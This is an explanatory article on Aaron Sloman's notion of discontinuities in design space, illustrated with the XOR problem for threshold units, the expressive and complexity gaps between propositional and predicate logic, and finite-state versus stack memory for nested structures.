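# Discontinuities in design space: when a new capability needs a new representational mechanism

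## What is a discontinuity in a space of designs?

Design space is the set of possible designs for systems that behave, such as animals, robots and programs. Aaron Sloman, a British philosopher and AI researcher, gave the term this broad sense. From 1984 onwards, he argued that to understand minds, we should explore the space of possible minds by asking which designs could exist, what each can do, and what changes lead from one to another.

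Some changes to a design are smooth, such as making a processor gradually faster. Others add a mechanism that the old design lacked, and no amount of smooth improvement to the old design can achieve what the new mechanism does. Sloman calls this second kind of change a discontinuity, and he thinks the space of designs contains many of them.

### Design space and niche space

Sloman's *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?* (1996) pairs design space with niche space, the set of possible requirements against which designs can be judged. Designs differ above all in their architecture, which is how a system is divided into large parts with different functions and how those parts are linked. Sloman compares this to the architecture of a building or a large organisation. He also notes that a single system has architectures at several levels, such as the hardware, a parsing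 algorithm that runs on it, and the modules of an operating system.

More than one design can usually fit a niche, as the diversity of living things suggests. Judging how well a design fits usually means describing trade-offs rather than answering yes or no. On this view, even the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, covers only a tiny part of niche space. A machine that passed it easily might still be unable to learn to fly an airliner.

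Sloman then asks about trajectories, the routes by which one design can turn into another. Some stay within a continuous region, such as a smooth increase in processing speed. He gives three examples of trajectories that cross a discontinuity. A system may gain a notation or mechanism that can in principle build nested symbolic structures of unbounded depth, such as a clause inside a clause inside a clause. It may move from propositional logic, which joins whole statements with words like "and" and "not", to predicate logic, whose quantifiers ("every", "some") reach inside a statement to the things it is about. Or a purely reactive system, which responds as soon as its triggering conditions hold, may acquire deliberative capabilities, which let it represent several possible actions, evaluate them and choose one before acting.

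Quantifiers and nesting are features of notations, about which logicians and computer scientists can prove theorems, but deliberation is part of how an agent is organised, and it is much less obvious what a proof would be about there. Sloman is fairly cautious, writing that both spaces are "likely to have many significant discontinuities". He cites software as support, because he thinks the structure of the space of software designs makes this obvious.

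### The single boundary and the continuum

According to Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* (2014), Sloman's 1984 paper *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* rejected the idea of a single division between minds and everything else, as well as that of a smooth continuum from the simplest creature to the cleverest. It proposed surveying what different behaving systems can do, then explaining the findings by the properties of virtual machines, machines that software defines and hardware runs.

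Nobody knows where to draw a single line between things with minds and things without them. People recognise clear cases of a mind but have no rule for the unclear ones, and arguments about foetuses, insects or computers go unresolved because the disputants do not agree on what would count as evidence. In the 1996 talk, Sloman therefore replaces the question "What is a mind?" with the question of how many kinds of mind there are and how their architectures and capabilities differ. He also warns against assuming that a sharp boundary exists. The existence of many discontinuities does not support the idea of one great divide. If anything it counts against it, since a system may be past some boundaries but not others.

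Charles Darwin saw minds as lying on a continuum. He held that the highest human thought could have developed from ordinary variation in intellect. He observed that mental faculties develop in every infant, and that we can trace a gradation from the feeblest human mind up to Newton's.

Sloman had two objections to this picture, which he was still pressing in 1998. The first is that some pairs of designs have nothing in between. A programming language either lets a procedure call itself or does not. A logic may have a restricted kind of quantifier instead of the full kind, but a designer must still add the restricted kind all at once. Darwin's infant is not a counterexample, because a child whose abilities seem to grow evenly may be gaining new underlying mechanisms one at a time.

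The second reason is that designs can't all be ranked in a single order. Many newborn mammals can walk, find the nipple and run with the herd shortly after birth. A newborn human can do almost nothing, but can gain far more abilities by learning. Which design is better depends on the niche and on when they are compared. Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, therefore proposes comparing designs the way the more useful consumer reports compare products, with a structured description of their strengths and weaknesses in various conditions that need not produce a single score.

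These reasons are independent of each other, and only the first is strictly about discontinuity. Colours have no single order from less to more, but one can pass from red to green through intermediate shades. Whole numbers are fully ordered but have gaps between them. So showing that minds can't be ranked on a single scale doesn't settle whether there are gaps between them.

The first reason also needs tightening, because a gap between two designs can be trivial. Yampolskiy treats every mind as a program, and every program as a string of binary digits, so each possible mind is a whole number and there are gaps everywhere. To prove that there are infinitely many minds, he takes a mind whose favourite number is N and copies it with N+1 in its place. No program lies between the two if N must be whole, but nobody would call the step important. He also generates new minds by adding a one-nanosecond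 delay after each computational step, which doesn't make a new kind of thinker either. If a discontinuity were only a gap with nothing in between, Sloman's thesis would be true but uninteresting. Sloman speaks of *significant* discontinuities, and presumably one is significant when the new design can do things the old one could not.

Some properties of minds could still vary by degrees even if designs differ by whole parts, just as fuel consumption varies by degrees among engines with three, four and six cylinders. Yampolskiy speculates that consciousness is one such property and that it grows with general intelligence. Yampolskiy also reports a scheme of Ivan Havel's that combines differences of degree with all-or-nothing differences. Havel assigns an axis to every conceivable ability. Measurable abilities get a numerical scale, others get only a ranking, and those that a system simply has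 or lacks get a yes-or-no axis. Havel's axes sort systems by what they can do, but Sloman wants to know what inside the systems explains those differences.

### Three senses of the word

Three different things go by the name of discontinuity, and much confusion comes from running them together.

A *design discontinuity* is a step between two designs with no working design in between, such as adding a part or an operation. An *expressive boundary* separates two classes of design when the second can do some task that no setting of the first can do. A *performance jump* is an abrupt rise in a measured score over time, training or scale. Finding a design discontinuity requires looking inside the system. Establishing an expressive boundary requires a proof, because the claim covers every possible setting. Detecting a performance jump requires only a test and a record of the results.

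Exclusive or (XOR) has all three and is simple enough to work through by hand. It is a function of two inputs, each 0 or 1, and is true when exactly one of them is 1.

The first design is a single threshold unit, the simplest kind of artificial neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and fires (gives the output 1) when the sum exceeds a threshold. Call the inputs x1 and x2, the weights w1 and w2, and the threshold t. For the unit to compute XOR, four things must hold:

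- With inputs 0 and 0 it must stay silent, so 0 ≤ t.
- With inputs 1 and 0 it must fire, so w1 > t.
- With inputs 0 and 1 it must fire, so w2 > t.
- With inputs 1 and 1 it must stay silent, so w1 + w2 ≤ t.

Adding the second and third inequalities gives w1 + w2 > 2t. By the first, t is not negative, so 2t is at least as large as t, and w1 + w2 > t. This contradicts the fourth, so no weights and threshold can satisfy all four.

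The contradiction needs all four conditions, as Humphrys points out in notes on the perceptron. If both weights are −4 and the threshold is −5, each weight exceeds the threshold and their sum, −8, falls below it, so the last three conditions hold. Only the first fails, because the unit fires when both inputs are off. A single unit can satisfy any three of the conditions, and so get three of the four cases right, but not all four. In a Caltech course exercise, students show that a single unit also cannot detect whether an odd number of many inputs are on, because fixing all but two of the inputs brings back the two-input problem.

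The proof holds for all real-valued weights, so more precise weights would not help. A faster unit would not help either, because it would still give the wrong answer.

### Adding one part

In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, the report that set out the now standard method of training networks with several layers, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) explain the failure in terms of similarity. A network that maps inputs straight to outputs tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs. But XOR requires the same output for the least similar inputs, 00 and 11, and likewise for 01 and 10. They also observe that a single unit could compute XOR if it were given a third input that was 1 whenever the other two were both 1. So the unit can already do the necessary adding and comparing, but it lacks a representation of both inputs being 1.

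A hidden unit, one that sits between input and output, can supply it. Let h be a unit that fires when x1 + x2 exceeds 1.5, which happens only when both inputs are on. Then let the output unit fire when

x1 + x2 − v·h > 0.5

where v is the strength with which h holds the output back. In Rumelhart and colleagues' version v is 2. Suppose instead that v starts at 0 and rises smoothly, while everything else stays fixed. Three of the four cases never change, because h is silent in them: with both inputs off the sum is 0 and the output stays silent, and with one input on the sum is 1 and it fires. All three are correct. Everything turns on the fourth case, with both inputs on, where the sum is 2 − v.

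| v | Sum when both inputs are on | Output fires? | Cases correct | Output of a graded unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | yes (wrong) | 75% | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.0 | yes (wrong) | 75% | 0.62 |
| 1.4 | 0.6 | yes (wrong) | 75% | 0.52 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | no (right) | 100% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.0 | no (right) | 100% | 0.38 |

Accuracy stays at 75% until v reaches 1.5, then jumps to 100%. The sum falls at a steady rate throughout, with no jump inside the network, and reaches the threshold at v = 1.5.

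The last column shows a graded output instead of the all-or-nothing one. This output is the logistic function of the sum minus 0.5, so it equals 0.5 when the sum is at the threshold and moves gradually towards 1 above it and 0 below it. If the score measures how close this output is to the correct value of 0, the network improves from the first increase in v, without a jump. The size of the jump in accuracy also depends on the test. It is 25 points when the four cases count equally. If both inputs were on in only one test item in a hundred, the same change to the network would raise accuracy from 99% to 100%.

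### How the three come apart

The design discontinuity in this example is the addition of the unit h, which a network either has or does not have. The influence of h, however, varies continuously with v and can start from zero. At v = 0, adding h does not change the network's behaviour, and the network still fires when at least one input is on.

The expressive boundary lies at v = 0, even though the network only begins to get XOR right at v = 1.5 when the other weights are fixed. An expressive boundary concerns what a class of designs can do under *any* setting, so the other weights are free to change. If v is 0.01, for example, the network can compute XOR with a weight of 0.005 on each input and an output threshold of 0.0025. One input alone contributes 0.005, so the output fires. Both together contribute 0.01, but h subtracts 0.01, so the output stays silent. The same rescaling works for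 any positive v, while no setting works at v = 0. If v increases smoothly and the other weights stay fixed, accuracy does not change as v passes zero and jumps only when v reaches 1.5.

Adding a part may also leave what a design can express unchanged, so the number of parts is a poor guide to what it can express. Rumelhart and colleagues note that hidden units whose output is proportional to their input provide no advantage. A weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum, so the four inequalities still apply, and even a thousand such units would not let the network compute XOR.

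A score can also jump without any new part or boundary. For example, a single threshold unit can compute AND, which is true only when both inputs are on. If both weights are 1 and the threshold rises smoothly from 0.5, the unit wrongly fires for one input alone until the threshold reaches 1. It then gets both of those cases right at once, and accuracy goes from 50% to 100%. That jump is twice the size of the one in the XOR network, yet only one setting changed, in a design that could already compute AND. A sudden rise in a score is therefore weak evidence of a new mechanism. The same difficulty arises on a much larger scale with benchmarks for AI systems.

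Whether the arrival of h is a discontinuity depends on the space of designs being considered. In the space of two-input networks with one hidden unit, it is not, because v can start at zero and grow, giving a smooth path from a network that behaves just like the single unit to one that computes XOR. In the space of single threshold units, no such path exists because no single unit can compute XOR. A claim that two designs are discontinuous is therefore incomplete without specifying the family of designs they belong to and which changes count as small.

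### Minsky and Papert's result

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, the researchers most associated with the limits of single-layer networks, studied what they called "the simplest learning machines" in *Perceptrons* (1969). Their perceptron is a little more complex than a single threshold unit. It has a set of detectors, each of which examines some of the input points, and one threshold unit that adds up their weighted outputs. The hope at the time was that detectors that each examined only a few points would be enough if there were many of them.

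The parity of a set of inputs is whether an odd number of them are on, so XOR is parity for two inputs. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute the parity of n inputs only if at least one of its detectors receives all n. In the two-input case, a detector that receives only x1 has one output for 0 and one for 1, so its output equals a constant plus a multiple of x1. Any sum of detectors that each receive one input is therefore a constant plus a weighted sum of x1 and x2, which the four inequalities rule out. The unit h succeeds because it receives both inputs. For larger n, the boundary separates perceptrons that have a detector receiving every input from those that do not, and adding any number of narrower detectors will not cross it.

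Rumelhart and colleagues credit Minsky and Papert with identifying both the limit that XOR exposes and its remedy. Minsky and Papert had pointed out that, given enough suitable hidden units, some recoding of the inputs always makes the required mapping possible. A familiar version of the history leaves out the remedy and has them concluding that XOR was beyond neural networks in general. In 1969, nobody had a dependable way to find the recoding. A simple learning rule provably finds the solution to any problem that a network without hidden units can solve, but no rule with an equally strong guarantee existed for networks with hidden units. A design may therefore be able to do a task under some setting but have no way to reach that setting.

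### Later uses of the idea

Sloman's 2008 paper proposes a method based on the thesis. Because the history of evolution is too long and complicated to retrace in full, he suggests that it may be most fruitful to identify the major design discontinuities and compare requirements and designs before and after each one. The XOR network allows a small-scale comparison of this kind, with the advantage that one can prove what changed.

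Other writers have mostly taken up the phrase "the space of possible minds". Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, used it in the subtitle of *Embodiment and the Inner Life*, a book about cognition and consciousness. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, a talk for the website Edge, Shanahan (2018) extends the space to extraterrestrial minds and to those that could have evolved but never did, and asks how consciousness is distributed through it.

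Luc Beaudoin, a cognitive scientist who wrote a doctoral thesis under Sloman's supervision, returned to these discontinuities in two 2026 essays. In *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent*, written under the name luccogzest, Beaudoin rejects a single scale of minds and identifies several discontinuities between designs. One is the architectural difference between a system that can plan and one that can also monitor and modify its own planning. Another is the difference between a system that pursues goals supplied by others and one that generates, revises and abandons its own top-level goals. With current AI in mind, Beaudoin counts the latter among the most important discontinuities.

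The later essay, luccogzest's *If Intelligence Isn't Binary, What Is It?*, distinguishes four conceptions of intelligence: as a yes-or-no property, as a quantity, as a profile of several abilities, and as a property of architectures. Beaudoin thinks each has its uses. A clinician deciding whether a patient can give consent, for example, needs a yes-or-no answer. But even a detailed profile treats every difference as a distance along some dimension, and Beaudoin thinks this is a mistake when one architecture lacks a mechanism that another has. An architecture that can schedule its own deliberation has a mechanism that one with no scheduler lacks, so the difference between them is more than distance along a scheduling dimension. On this account, new mechanisms, control layers and communication pathways create "genuine discontinuities".

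In the terms above, these are design discontinuities. It is harder to say whether they are also expressive boundaries, because they come with nothing like the four inequalities. For example, a system given one very broad goal, such as keeping a household running, will derive, revise and drop many lesser goals, and it is not clear what task it could not do that a system setting its own goals could. Test results alone are unlikely to settle the question. Beaudoin imagines two systems that do equally well on a planning task, one by building explicit alternative futures and comparing them, and the other by relying on learned statistical regularities.

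## What can predicate logic express that propositional logic cannot?

The step from propositional to predicate logic is a good test of Sloman's claim because logicians can prove what each notation can express. Over a fixed list of objects, both can express the same things, and predicate logic is only more compact. When the list has no fixed length, predicate logic can express things that propositional logic cannot.

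### Statements and objects

Propositional logic uses a single letter for a whole statement. Let A stand for "Ann is a parent of Bob", B for "Bob is a parent of Cal" and C for "Ann is a grandparent of Cal". The letters do not show that A and B both mention Bob, so C follows from A and B only with an added rule that combines the letters, "if A and B, then C". That rule covers only these three people, so another family needs new letters and another rule.

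Predicate logic, also called first-order logic, has names for objects, symbols for properties and relations, variables that can stand for any object, and the quantifiers "for every" and "there is". "Ann is a parent of Bob" becomes Parent(Ann, Bob). "Everyone has a parent" becomes "for every x there is a y such that Parent(y, x)". Swapping the quantifiers changes the meaning. "There is a y such that for every x, Parent(y, x)" means that one person is everyone's parent.

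A single rule now covers all families:

for every x, y and z, if Parent(x, y) and Parent(y, z), then Grandparent(x, z)

To use it, a system must temporarily assign Ann to x, Bob to y and Cal to z. A system that works only with whole-statement letters does not need this operation, which is called variable binding.

### Expanding the rule into instances

In planning research, grounding means replacing a rule with its instances, one for each way of assigning objects to the variables. With 100 people, each of x, y and z can be any of them, so the rule has 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 instances. Writing these instances takes 20,000 propositional letters, 10,000 for who is a parent of whom and 10,000 for who is a grandparent of whom. Some instances are pointless, such as those in which Ann is her own parent, but removing every instance that puts the same person in two roles still leaves 970,200.

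Adding a 101st person raises the number of instances to 101³ = 1,030,301, because 30,301 new instances mention that person. The quantified rule does not change. In general, a rule with k variables has nᵏ instances over n objects, so a great-grandparent rule, with four variables, has 100 million instances for 100 people.

Grounding also removes the quantifiers. "For every" becomes a long chain of "and", and "there is" becomes a chain of "or". With 100 people, "Everyone has a parent" becomes 100 statements, each with 100 alternatives. For a fixed list of people the expansion is exact, because the rule is true exactly when all its instances are. Predicate logic's only advantage here is succinctness, meaning that it can describe the same behaviour in less space. An agent that only met those 100 people could in principle work from the instances alone.

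A system can also acquire the instances gradually, and its score can rise as it does. Suppose a test draws x, y and z independently from a population of 200 people. A system with all the instances for 100 of these people covers (100/200)³ = 12.5% of the cases. With 150 people it covers 42%, and with 200 it covers them all, although it never gains a variable. The quantified rule would already apply to a 201st person, but the list would contain no instances about them.

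### A gap that no finite list closes

For some sentences of predicate logic, even a very long list gives the wrong answer. Take a relation R, which can be read as "comes before", and three conditions on it:

- Nothing comes before itself: for every x, not R(x, x).
- The relation is transitive: for every x, y and z, if R(x, y) and R(y, z), then R(x, z).
- Everything has something after it: for every x there is a y such that R(x, y).

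Suppose there are only two objects, a and b. Something must come after a, and it cannot be a itself, so R(a, b) holds. Likewise, something must come after b, so R(b, a) holds. R(a, a) then follows by transitivity, but the first condition forbids it.

The same thing happens with any finite number of objects. If we start at any of n objects and keep moving to a later one, the first n + 1 stops must include some object twice. By transitivity that object comes before itself, which is a contradiction. The domain, meaning the collection of objects that the variables range over, must therefore be infinite. The three conditions are consistent, because the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on satisfy them when R means "less than". *The Triguarded Fragment* (Kieroński, Rudolph and Šimkus, 2026) gives a geographical version, in which the relation "south of" is transitive, no place is south of itself, and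 whenever one place is south of another there is a third between them.

Grounding the three conditions over any finite number of objects produces a propositional formula that contradicts itself, even though the conditions can all be true together. This is an expressive boundary in the strict sense because the proof covers every finite number of objects. Grounding over an infinite domain would not help either, because "there is a y" would become an endless chain of "or", and a formula has to be finite.

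### What the extra power costs

A propositional formula with n letters has 2ⁿ possible assignments of true and false, so a formula with 20 letters has 1,048,576. A program can find out whether any assignment makes the formula true by trying them all. This may take very long, but it always ends. Propositional logic is therefore decidable, which means that a program can answer every such question correctly in a finite time. In practice, programs called SAT solvers are usually much faster than trying every assignment.

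The central question for predicate logic is whether a sentence is valid, meaning true in every domain and under every reading of its relation symbols. The University of Washington's lecture slides *Finite Model Theory* (2025) set out the classic results. Kurt Gödel proved that every valid sentence has a proof from a standard set of axioms. A program can list all possible proofs, so if the sentence is valid, the program will eventually find its proof. If the sentence is not valid, the program may search forever. Logicians call such a problem semi-decidable. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can always give an answer. A sentence can describe the run of any computer program, so a method for deciding validity would also decide whether any given program ever stops, which Turing proved impossible.

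The undecidability of predicate logic is closely tied to sentences like the three conditions on R. To find out whether a sentence is satisfiable, meaning true in at least one domain, we can run two searches side by side. In the first, we search for a proof that the sentence is contradictory. In the second, we go through finite domains in order of size until we find one in which the sentence is true. The first search ends if the sentence is contradictory, and the second ends if it is true in some finite domain. Both run forever only when the sentence is satisfiable but true only in infinite domains, so a language that contains no such sentences is decidable.

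The difficulty remains even if domains must be finite. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can always tell whether a sentence is true in some finite domain. If the size is fixed at 100 objects, a program can decide the question by grounding the sentence, but no program can always work out in advance how large a domain it has to try.

### Planning with and without variables

Planning gives a more practical measure of what variables add. A planning problem consists of an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. In the standard formalism, STRIPS, a state is a set of facts, and each action lists the facts that must hold beforehand, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. *Lifted Planning*, by Corrêa and De Giacomo, gives an example in which a truck has to fetch a package from location a and take it to c. The example has three action schemas, "move", "pick" and "drop", each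 with three variables. With five objects (three locations, the truck and the package), each schema has 5³ = 125 instances, for a total of 375. Most make no sense, such as driving the package to the truck. Only 10 could ever be carried out, and the plan uses five.

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete when actions have no variables. This means that a program can decide it using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the problem, and that it is as hard as any problem that can be solved within such a limit. Plans can be extremely long. With 20 possible facts there are about a million states, and the shortest plan may pass through a large share of them. A program can check whether such a plan exists without storing it. It picks a state as the halfway point, checks whether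 a plan leads from the start to that state and from there to the goal, and halves each part again in the same way. After 20 halvings each part is a single action, and the program has stored only about 20 states at once. If one halfway state fails, the program tries another and reuses the memory.

The result holds even if each action has only two preconditions and two effects. Bylander points out that it also holds for any planner architecture, whether reactive or deliberative.

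*Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning* (Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian, 1995) compares planning with and without variables over a finite set of objects. The table gives the complexity of deciding whether a plan exists.

| What actions can do | Without variables | With variables |
|---|---|---|
| Add and delete facts | PSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| Only add facts, but may require that some fact is false | NP | NEXPTIME |
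| Only add facts, and only require that facts are true | P | EXPTIME |

In each row, the class on the right allows exponentially more time or memory than the one on the left. Planning with variables is harder relative to the length of the description because a short description can stand for an enormous problem. For example, a relation with ten places over two objects gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 facts, and so 2¹⁰²⁴ possible states. Adding an eleventh place lengthens the description by a few symbols but doubles the number of facts.

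The gap in complexity between planning with variables and planning without them disappears if there is a limit on how many places a relation can have and how many variables an action can have. It also disappears if the actions are fixed in advance and only the objects and goals change. This would be true of a delivery company that always uses the same three action schemas, however many packages it has.

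Function symbols make a much larger difference. With a symbol such as next(x), a finite description can generate infinitely many names: next(a), next(next(a)) and so on. Erol and colleagues proved that planning then becomes only semi-decidable, even if actions delete nothing and have at most one precondition each. Variables over a finite list make planning harder but leave it decidable, so the loss of decidability comes from the unlimited supply of objects.

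Planning software has moved back and forth between the two representations. According to Corrêa and De Giacomo, most leading planners from the mid-1990s to the late 2010s grounded a task, then worked with the propositional version. This often sped up the search, but Blaas Correa (2024), in *Planning with different representations*, notes that a task with a short plan can become intractable just because its grounded version is so large. Newer "lifted" planners keep the variables and produce instances only as needed.

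A planner can also ground only part of a problem. *When both Grounding and not Grounding are Bad* (Filipe and Behnke, 2026) describes planners that keep the variables in the actions but ground part of the state description. The formula they give to a SAT solver grows linearly with the length of the plan, whereas the formula from LiSAT, the leading lifted planner of this type, grows quadratically. The partly grounded versions beat LiSAT in five of nine test domains, while a version that grounded the whole state was not competitive. When the set of objects is finite, a designer can therefore choose which parts of the problem to ground.

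### Languages in between

Sloman described the step as going from propositional logic to *full* predicate logic, but there are many languages between the two. Logicians usually obtain them by restricting predicate logic until it becomes decidable.

Quantifiers alone do not account for the gap between predicate and propositional logic. Monadic logic has variables and quantifiers, but its predicates express only properties, such as "is a dog", and not relations between objects. With three properties, an object can have one of 2³ = 8 profiles. If the language also has no equals sign, objects with the same profile are interchangeable, so a domain needs only one of each. Any satisfiable sentence with three properties is therefore true in some domain of at most eight objects, and we can decide whether a sentence is satisfiable by grounding it over domains up to that size.

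Two-variable logic allows relations but only two variables, which a sentence can reuse. It can express "Cal has a grandparent" as "there is a y such that Parent(y, Cal) and there is an x such that Parent(x, y)". Michael Mortimer proved in 1975 that every satisfiable two-variable sentence is true in some finite domain. *On the Decision Problem for Two-Variable First-Order Logic*, by Grädel, Kolaitis and Vardi, then showed that the size of this domain need be at most exponential in the length of the sentence.

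Two variables therefore cannot express the grandparent rule. Suppose some two-variable sentence were equivalent to it. Replacing both Parent and Grandparent in that sentence with R would give a two-variable sentence for transitivity. The other two conditions on R need only two variables, so combining all three would give a two-variable sentence that can be true only in an infinite domain. Mortimer proved that no such sentence exists.

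The guarded fragment instead allows any number of variables, but a quantifier can only range over objects that some relation already links. "Whenever a country borders a sea, there is a coast between them" is allowed because "borders" links the country and the sea, and "coast between" links all three. In the grandparent rule, no single relation links x, y and z. No guarded sentence needs an infinite domain either, so the same argument shows that no rewording of the rule would fit.

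Description logics are languages for recording knowledge about a subject in a form that programs can reason with. In an example from Kieroński and colleagues, every Baltic state borders the Baltic Sea and no other sea, and Germany borders the North Sea. A program can infer from this that Germany is not a Baltic state. Many description logics translate into both the two-variable fragment and the guarded fragment, but they are usually weaker than the two-variable fragment. Mainstream ones cannot express "every country and every sea either border each other or are detached", for example. Some richer description logics allow the grandparent rule, under restrictions that keep them decidable.

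Kieroński and colleagues combined the two-variable and guarded fragments into the triguarded fragment, which requires a guard only when the quantified formula has three or more free variables. The triguarded fragment is decidable if the use of equality is restricted but undecidable if it is not, even though the two-variable and guarded fragments are each decidable with unrestricted equality.

A logic can describe situations that require an infinite domain and still be decidable. Two-variable logic with "there is exactly one" added can describe a relation in which every element has exactly one successor, no two elements share a successor, and at least one element is not a successor. No finite domain meets all three conditions, because n elements would have n different successors, so every element would be a successor. The whole numbers meet them, with 0 as the element that is not a successor.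 *Complexity of Two-Variable Logic with Counting* (Pacholski, Szwast and Tendera, 1997) proved that this language is decidable and in the same complexity class as two-variable logic without counting.

| Language | Some sentences need an infinite domain | Decidable |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | no | yes |
| Monadic logic | no | yes |
| Two-variable logic | no | yes |
| Guarded fragment | no | yes |
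| Triguarded fragment, restricted equality | no | yes |
| Two-variable logic with "exactly one" | yes | yes |
| Triguarded fragment, free equality | yes | no |
| Full predicate logic | yes | no |

These languages divide the move from propositional to predicate logic into several smaller steps, but each step is still discrete. A language has two variables or three, and it either has "exactly one" or lacks it. This fits Sloman's view that a designer must add even a restricted quantifier all at once. But it counts against treating the whole move as one discontinuity, because quantifiers, the ability to require an infinite domain and undecidability appear at different steps. The size of a change in the grammar is also a poor guide to its effect. Free use of the equals sign makes the triguarded fragment undecidable, while adding "exactly one" to two-variable logic leaves its complexity class unchanged.

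The languages also can't be ranked in a single order of expressive power. *What You Always Wanted to Know About Datalog* (Ceri, Gottlob and Tanca, 1989) describes Datalog, a language for querying databases with if-then rules. The grandparent rule is a typical Datalog rule. With 100 people there are only 10,000 possible grandparent facts, so a program that keeps applying the rule must eventually stop. Basic Datalog cannot express "everyone has a parent", because its rules can't introduce a person the database doesn't name. But it can define ancestors with two rules: a parent is an ancestor, and a parent of an ancestor is an ancestor.

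Full predicate logic cannot define "ancestor" in terms of "parent". Suppose some formula did, and that by this formula a person a is an ancestor of a person b. We can then add an endless list of assumptions: a is not b's parent, not b's grandparent, not b's great-grandparent, and so on. Any finite number of these assumptions can be true together, because a may be a more distant ancestor. A proof of a contradiction can use only finitely many assumptions, so the whole list is free of contradiction, and by Gödel's completeness theorem some domain satisfies it. In that domain a would be an ancestor of b at no number of generations, which is impossible. Datalog can define "ancestor", so it can express something that full predicate logic cannot, although full predicate logic can also express things that Datalog cannot.

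Urquhart (2000), in *From philosophy to 'applied' model theory*, notes that there is no weakest sentence that requires an infinite domain; for any such sentence, there is another that demands less. If there were a weakest one, every other sentence with no finite domain would imply it, so a program could recognise all such sentences by searching for a proof of the weakest one from each of them. By running this search alongside a search through finite domains, the program could always tell whether a sentence is true in some finite domain, which Trakhtenbrot proved impossible.

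## Why does unbounded nesting need a different kind of memory?

Another of Sloman's discontinuities is the ability to build nested structures of unbounded depth. A system that handles such nesting has to keep track of every structure it has started but not yet finished, and the number of these can grow without limit. A machine with a fixed number of internal states cannot do this, however many states it has.

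### Sentences within sentences, plans within plans

English has pairs of words that depend on each other across a gap, such as "if" and "then". Noam Chomsky pointed out in *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956) that a whole sentence can fill the gap and can itself contain another such pair. In "If either the train is late or the bus is full, then we will walk", the "either" and "or" come between the "if" and "then". A listener has to remember the "if" while processing the "either", and the inner pair has to be completed before the outer one. The grammar sets no limit on how many pairs can be open at once.

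Repetition alone does not need a different kind of memory. *One model for the learning of language* gives the example of a row of adjectives before a noun. A speaker can always add another adjective without knowing how many came before.

Plans can nest too. In *Finitary Models of Language Users* (1963), the psychologist George Miller and Chomsky describe a task with three parts, the first of which has parts of its own. Someone who wants to cook dinner may first have to go shopping, and may have to refuel the car before that. They have to remember the postponed steps and return to them in the right order. Miller and Chomsky thought that a stack, the kind of memory that suits nested sentences, would also suit many other kinds of complicated behaviour.

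### States, stacks and tapes

In the theory of computation, a language is a set of strings of symbols. A machine recognises a language if it accepts every string in the set and no others.

A *finite-state machine* has a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and input symbol. Its current state is its only memory. Two states are enough to check whether a string has an even number of b's, because the machine can switch state at every b.

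A *stack* is a pile of symbols with no limit on its height. A machine can push a symbol onto the top or pop the top one off, but it cannot read the symbols below it.

A *tape* is a row of cells. A machine can move along it in either direction, reading and writing symbols, so it can return to an old symbol without throwing away the newer ones. A finite-state machine with an unlimited tape is a Turing machine.

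The Chomsky hierarchy sorts languages by the memory a machine needs to recognise them. Each class in the table contains all the classes above it.

| Class | Memory besides the states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | none | any number of a's, then any number of b's |
| Context-free | a stack | a string followed by its mirror image, such as abba |
| Context-sensitive | a tape no longer than a fixed multiple of the input | a string followed by a copy of itself, such as abab |
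| Recursively enumerable | an unlimited tape | descriptions of programs that eventually stop |

The machines in the two middle classes can guess, for example, where the middle of a mirror-image string falls. They accept a string if at least one possible guess succeeds.

### Why a finite-state machine cannot match a's with b's

The simplest version of nesting is the language ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, in which some number of a's is followed by the same number of b's. Each a acts as an opening bracket and each b as a closing one. Suppose a finite-state machine with k states recognises this language.

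1. Give the machine a string of one a, then start again with two a's, and so on up to k + 1. There are k + 1 strings but only k states, so two of the strings must leave the machine in the same state. Call their lengths i and j.
2. After the i a's, add i b's. The result is in the language, so the machine must accept it.
3. After the j a's, add i b's. The machine reads the same b's from the same state, so it goes through the same states as before and accepts this string too.
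4. But j and i are different, so the second string is not in the language. This contradicts the assumption that the machine recognises it.

A three-state machine, for example, must reach the same state on at least two of the strings a, aa, aaa and aaaa. If it does so on a and aaaa, and it accepts ab, it must also accept aaaab. A fourth state could distinguish these four strings, but five strings would cause the same problem. The argument works for any finite number of states, so this is an expressive boundary.

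Chomsky used a similar argument to show that English is not a finite-state language. He showed that a finite-state machine needs at least 2ᵐ states to handle a sentence with m dependencies of this kind, and the number of dependencies in English sentences has no upper limit. If sentence length were capped, the proof would no longer apply, but the machine would have to be very large.

### From one counter to a stack

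A counter is enough to match a's with b's. It goes up by one for each a and down by one for each b, and the machine accepts if the count ends at zero without ever going below it. The machine also needs three states: one for reading a's, one for reading b's, and one for strings already known to be invalid, such as those with an a after a b. The same three states work for a million a's, because only the count has to grow.

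A counter can check brackets of one type, such as (()()). With two types, it can't distinguish the correct string ([]) from the incorrect ([)], because the number of open brackets goes 1, 2, 1, 0 in both. Separate counters for round and square brackets don't help, because they don't record which bracket opened last. In ([)] the round count goes 1, 1, 0, 0 and the square count goes 0, 1, 1, 0, so both end at zero even though the string is incorrect.

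A machine cannot make up for this with more states. Suppose it has 100 states and a counter that changes by at most one per symbol. After 11 opening brackets the count is between 0 and 11, so there are at most 100 × 12 = 1,200 combinations of state and count. But 11 opening brackets of two types can form 2¹¹ = 2,048 different sequences. At least two sequences must therefore lead to the same state and count, so if the machine accepts the right closing brackets for one, it also accepts them for the other, where they are wrong. With more states, or any fixed number of extra counters, the machine still fails on longer strings, because the number of sequences doubles with every bracket.

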